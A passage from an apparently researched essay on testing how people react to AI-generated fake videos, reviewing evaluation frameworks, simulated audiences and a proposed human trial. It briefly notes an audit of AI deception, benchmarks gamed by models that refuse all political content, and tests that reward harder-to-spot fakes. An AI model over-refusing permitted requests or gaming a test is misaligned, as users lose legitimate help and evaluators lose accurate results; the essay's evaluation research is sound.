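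### Evaluations that look beyond a model's output

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety testing into three layers. Capability tests examine what a model produces, human interaction tests examine what happens to people who use it or see its output, and systemic impact tests examine effects on society, such as a loss of trust in the media. For a fake video, testers would ask whether the model can make it, whether viewers believe it, and whether people in their town come to trust recordings less.

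The framework from Weidinger and colleagues comes closer to covering reaction-mediated harm than most, because they want testers to check whether contact with AI makes people disbelieve established facts. But when they discuss which false content could mislead people, they treat a video of a cat scuba diving as harmless because nobody would take it at face value. That video probably is harmless, but the invented video of Marsh filling the library with penguins was just as hard to believe, and it led to a crowd breaking up a council meeting. To record such harm, testers would also have to ask what viewers might do to the person shown.

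In an October 2023 survey, Weidinger and colleagues found few tests of human interaction or systemic impact, and no tests of any kind that covered video. Video generators have improved greatly in the three years since.

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) criticises tests that score a model's replies to isolated prompts, and proposes studying harm that develops as people keep using an AI system. This approach would suit the case of Carol, the AI persona that gave advice about slugs for a year, but it wouldn't cover Marsh's, because she never used the model that made the fake of her.

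Developers may also have little reason to run such tests. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources. They looked at seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, but left out effects on society such as trust, because those depend on how people deploy a model. In interviews, developers gave low priority to disclosing information such as costs and moderation labour unless it helped to sell the product or a rule required it. Developers would probably also give low priority to a voluntary test of ridicule.

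Some benchmarks use test material chosen for how much harm it would do if people believed it. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts supporting claims from outlets linked to Russia, China and Iran. They scored each model by the share of its responses that neither repeated the claim nor made it worse, and scores ranged from 9.3% to 91.0%. To choose the claims, they had a language model assume each one was false and rate, from 1 to 10, how harmful it would be if a large share of citizens believed it. A claim that the government was about to impose martial law would be rated 10.

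Researchers could add a second rating for how harmful the claim would be if everyone saw it and nobody believed it. A crude sexual story about a named journalist might score 2 on the first rating and 7 on the second. Both ratings would still be a model's guesses, so researchers would need to compare some of them with how people actually react.

### The UK AI Security Institute's research

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that studies serious risks from advanced AI. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists the mass spread of AI-generated content among the large-scale risks that its societal resilience work should model. AISI studies human influence separately, mostly through laboratory studies of whether AI can persuade, deceive or manipulate individuals.

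UK AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* sets four priorities for the societal resilience team: overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence on AI, fraud and other crime, and instability in the financial system. The team is also interested in monitoring several broader risks, including AI's impact on the information ecosystem. A UK AISI job advert lists "undermining trust in information" among the risks its Societal Impacts team studies, but an advert is weak evidence of what the team will measure.

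The team chooses harms that it thinks it can track, so a harm may be left out simply because nobody has worked out how to measure it. The team already plans to scrape data and run experiments on how people use AI, and both methods could help. The scraped data would have to include replies as well as the fakes, and the experiments would need participants who only see what other people make with AI, as Marsh's neighbours did. The team would also need to measure how often people reject genuine clips now, as a baseline for later results.

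### Simulated audiences

Simulated social networks let researchers test a campaign without exposing real people to it. In the IO Factory system that Olejnik and colleagues describe, each simulated civilian holds opinions on a scale from 0 to 10. When a civilian sees a post, the program calculates how far an opinion moves by multiplying several numbers, including how persuasive a language model judges the post to be and how much the civilian trusts its source. A post with a persuasiveness of zero therefore changes no opinions, even if every civilian sees it and half of them write insulting replies.

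In one simulated campaign, average trust in public institutions fell 0.336 points more than in matched runs without the campaign. This was ordinary persuasion, though it looks a little like general suspicion. Trust fell when the judge found posts against public institutions persuasive, not when civilians discovered the accounts were fake.

Researchers could have the program lower a simulated civilian's trust in genuine sources each time that civilian recognised a fake, so genuine posts would move the civilian's opinions less. If a true correction moves an opinion by 0.2 points when trust is 0.8, the same correction would move it by 0.15 points when trust is 0.6. Researchers would still need experiments with people to measure how much trust falls.

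*Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* (Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues, 2026) measured reach and belief change in a network of 1,000 agents. The most effective tactic was to post counterarguments in reply to messages that expressed a popular view. When attackers controlled 4% of the accounts, these replies reached more than 90% of ordinary agents in four of five runs. Agreement with the popular view fell, whereas it rose without the attack.

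In this simulator, an agent's chances of replying or sharing depend on its demographic profile, so a hilarious fake is no more likely to draw replies or shares than a dull one. To record ridicule, the researchers would need to use agents whose actions depend on what they think of a post, and count hostile replies. To record suspicion, they could ask each agent whether a genuine post was authentic, before and after the agent saw the campaign. Buitrago López and colleagues want future work to cover outcomes other than belief.

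The results may also depend on which language model plays the audience. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) audited AI systems for deceptive behaviour in conversation, using one model as the user and another as the judge. Changing the simulated user raised the share of GPT-5.5's conversations that passed from 82% to more than 90%. When the conversations stayed the same and only the judge changed, GPT-5.5's pass rate ranged from 80% to 95%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each ranked first of three systems when acting as the judge.

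A simulated crowd could have the same weakness. If one model plays teenagers who find the envelope joke funny and another plays teenagers who find it cruel, we would learn more about the models than about teenagers. Simulations could still help researchers choose which fakes to show to real people.

### An illustrative trial with people

A hypothetical trial would test reactions directly. Researchers hire an actor to play Marsh, whom participants know only as a councillor in another town. They film her talking about library opening hours, then use the model they are testing to make a fake in which she takes an envelope of cash. They randomly assign participants to four groups.

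| Group | What participants see |
|---|---|
| No synthetic item | The genuine library clip |
| Undisclosed fake | The bribery fake, with no sign that AI made it |
| Fake later revealed | The same fake, followed by a notice that AI made it |
| False accusation | The genuine library clip, followed by a false notice that AI made it |

Two groups see the library clip, but only one sees the false notice, so comparing them shows the effect of the accusation. Comparing the two groups that see the fake shows the effect of revealing that it is fake. Differences between the fake and the library clip are harder to interpret, because participants may think worse of politicians after any story about a bribe, so a fifth group could read about the alleged bribe without seeing a video.

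Everyone then judges the same 20 new clips of other people, ten genuine and ten fake, in random order. Wolf and colleagues used a similar sequence but showed only genuine videos at the end. Geissler and colleagues tested people on both real and fake images.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What would suggest harm |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | How well participants tell the fake clips from the genuine ones (*d′*) | They get worse at it |
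| Wrongly rejected genuine items | How many of the ten genuine clips they call fake | They reject more |
| Hostility to the person shown | Ratings of Marsh, and comments that attack her | Lower ratings or more attacks |
| Sharing and its motive | Whether they pass on the clip of Marsh in a closed mock feed, and why | More people share it to mock or shame her |
| Willingness to take part in discussion | Whether they accept an invitation to a moderated online discussion of local issues | Fewer accept |

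Counting only the fakes that participants catch wouldn't be enough, since they could catch more simply by calling more clips fake.

The question about motive matters because people share the same content for different reasons. Owen would share the fake to humiliate Marsh, her friend to condemn it, and Dina because she believed it. The invitation to a discussion tests whether people withdraw because they expect to meet bots or fear becoming the next target.

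Researchers would need to test many fakes to learn about a model rather than a single video. They could write 20 scripts and have the new model, its predecessor and a cheap older tool each make a video from every script. If the new model's fakes caused no more hostility or doubt than the others, releasing it would probably add little harm of this kind per fake, though people might make many more fakes.

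### How many people the trial needs

For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people in each is roughly

*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²*

where *d* is the effect the researchers want to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. For an effect of 0.1, the trial needs about 1,570 people per group, or 6,280 in all four.

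An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small but could matter. If participants wrongly reject two of the ten genuine clips on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the effect is 0.15 more rejected clips per person. If a million people each saw the fake and then ten genuine clips, they would reject about 150,000 more of those genuine clips.

Smaller effects need far larger trials. Trust fell by 0.05 standard deviations among German newspaper readers who took the quiz on AI pictures, and detecting an effect that small would take about 6,280 people in each group. With 50 people per group, as Wolf and colleagues may have had, a study can reliably detect only effects of about 0.56 standard deviations or more, so we learn very little if it finds nothing.

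The trial would also need extra people to allow for multiple comparisons and dropouts. If researchers compare three groups with the first and tighten the significance threshold accordingly, they need about 2,090 people per group. If a fifth of participants don't return for a later survey, they must recruit about 2,620 per group, or nearly 10,500 in total. Akbulut and colleagues recruited almost that many to study one model.

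Rare reactions are harder to detect. Suppose that 2% of one group shares the clip to mock Marsh and 3% of another group does. Although the second rate is 50% higher, the researchers would need about 3,800 people per group to detect the difference reliably. This is a problem because a few enthusiastic mockers may do most of the harm.

### Consent and debriefing

Participants should agree beforehand to a study in which some material may be false, and every group should read the same wording. The ChangeMyView users in the University of Zurich's experiment never had that choice. The actor should approve every script, and participants shouldn't be able to download the clips. Only the researchers should see the comments about Marsh, and they shouldn't ask for insults.

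If the councillor is fictional, nobody can turn up outside a real supermarket with envelopes. But participants have no history with her, so they might react much less strongly than a real politician's enemies would. Some content, such as sexual deepfakes, isn't suitable for a trial at all, because researchers would have to make new examples for strangers to watch. They can interview people who have been targets instead.

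The debrief in the studies by Akbulut and colleagues included a video, a written explanation and a mandatory quiz. Researchers running a trial of reactions should also tell participants which clips were genuine, especially the people who saw the false accusation. If they only warn everyone that fakes are convincing, the debrief could cause the distrust that the trial is meant to measure. They could check for this by asking participants to judge a few more genuine clips at the end.

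Deciding when to debrief participants is harder. In the experiment with fakes of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma, according to Petrova, participants answered questions at the start, two days later, and three days after that. Such follow-ups are essential because most of the damage to the politicians' reputations had faded by the last one. But waiting to debrief participants leaves them misled in the meantime, and if researchers debrief them immediately, their later answers reflect both the fake and the correction.

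Letting participants hold a false belief about a fictional councillor for a few days is probably acceptable, but a month is harder to justify. The researchers could debrief everyone after the first week and survey them again after a month. The later survey would show what effects remained after a correction, which is useful because people often correct fakes outside studies too.

### Effects that build up

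A trial that shows each person one fake can't measure the effect of seeing hundreds. Suppose Lena sees one fake a week, and each one makes her reject one more genuine clip in every hundred. If half of this effect wears off each week, her extra rejections level off at about two in every hundred. If the effect never wears off and keeps adding up, she rejects 52 more in every hundred after a year. Researchers who questioned her right after her first fake would get the same result in both cases.

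People in the group that sees no synthetic item have probably already seen plenty of fakes outside the trial, so the trial measures the effect of seeing one more. If the first few fakes cause most of the harm, the trial will find almost no effect, even if fakes have already made people much more suspicious.

Researchers could survey the same panel of people every few months, asking them to judge a fresh mix of clips and provide a record of what they had seen online. This would improve on studies that ask about past exposure only once. In the study of the Kim Kardashian deepfake, the link between earlier exposure and belief was stronger among people who got most of their news from social media, according to Times Higher Education. But researchers hadn't chosen who saw the video beforehand, so people who had seen it may already have differed from those who hadn't. Even a panel can't remove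 this problem completely, and repeated tests may teach its members to spot fakes. Adding new members each round and comparing them with existing members would show how much the existing members had learned from the tests.

Developers could also stagger a release. Suppose a company offers a video tool in 20 towns in March and in 20 similar towns in September. By August, the share of genuine clips that people wrongly reject has risen from 20% to 24% in the first group of towns and from 20% to 21% in the second. The tool then seems to account for about three percentage points of the four-point rise in the first group.

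The main difficulty is that fake videos from the first 20 towns can spread to everyone else, which would raise suspicion everywhere and make the comparison underestimate the effect. A staggered release would work better for harm that stays local, such as fakes that pupils make of their classmates. Weidinger and colleagues point out that a pilot release already exposes some people to risk and that effects can change once everyone has the technology. They think harm to society can be anticipated before release but measured only afterwards. A developer could still stop the release after the first 20 towns.

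### Objections to testing reactions

One objection is that crude tools already provoke these reactions, so a new model adds little. This may well be true of ridicule. People laughed at clumsy fakes long before current models, and in one experiment implausible fakes hurt politicians more than plausible ones did. Comparing a new model with an older tool would show whether better fakes make ridicule worse. If they don't, developers can drop ridicule from the test.

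False claims that real evidence is fake are different because they depend on what people think AI can do. One of Mubarak Ardol's critics argued that his leaked recording had to be real because two voices overlapped in a way that AI couldn't yet produce. That argument stops working once a model can produce such overlap, even if nobody uses the model to make a fake. Researchers could test for this effect by demonstrating the new model to half of the participants in the false-accusation group before they hear the accusation. If those participants accept the accusation more often, release alone would make real evidence easier to dismiss.

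A developer might also object that it isn't responsible for what other people choose to do. The teenagers decided to wave envelopes at Marsh without instructions from a model. But persuasion tests already count people's own decisions, such as how Dina voted. Predicting a reaction doesn't settle who is to blame for it, and the best remedy may be better moderation on the forum. The objection is stronger when the reaction is justified. People who are angry with the maker of a fake may have done nothing wrong, so testers should count hostility to Marsh separately from hostility to whoever faked the video.

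Scepticism can also be healthy, for example in someone who used to believe every video. The German readers who became slightly less trusting also visited their newspaper's website more. The trial should therefore not count a fall in trust as harm by itself. It could include a button that shows who published each clip. Lena would be responding sensibly if she became more doubtful, pressed the button and then accepted the clips from reliable publishers. If she rejected all 20 without checking, she would miss ten genuine ones. Researchers should decide before the trial how many extra fakes people would have to catch to make up for each genuine clip they reject. Otherwise, they could describe almost any result as healthy.

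The most troubling objection is that a test could encourage developers to make fakes more convincing. If a model loses points whenever viewers spot a fake and react badly, its developer can raise the score by fixing visible errors, such as a thumb that passes through an envelope.

In the earlier example of a fake with 100,000 viewers, 5,000 believed it, 60,000 recognised it, and the total harm was 12,750 units. Suppose a better model makes a version that 60,000 people believe and only 5,000 recognise. If the harm per person in each group stays the same, the total rises to 62,250 units, nearly five times as much. But the harm from people who recognise the fake falls from 6,000 units to 500, so a test that counted only this harm would show a large improvement.

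Developers should report the harm from people believing a fake together with the harm from how people react to it, and nobody should reward a model because its fakes are harder to spot. It makes more sense to reward a model for refusing to make a damaging fake of a real person, or for attaching a label that viewers can see.

Quelle and colleagues found that many of the models that resisted propaganda did so by avoiding political content altogether. If a reaction test rewards refusals, a model could do well in the same way, by refusing every joke about a politician. Testers should therefore include requests that a model ought to accept, such as a cartoon about Marsh's library budget, alongside requests it ought to refuse, such as a picture of her taking a bribe.
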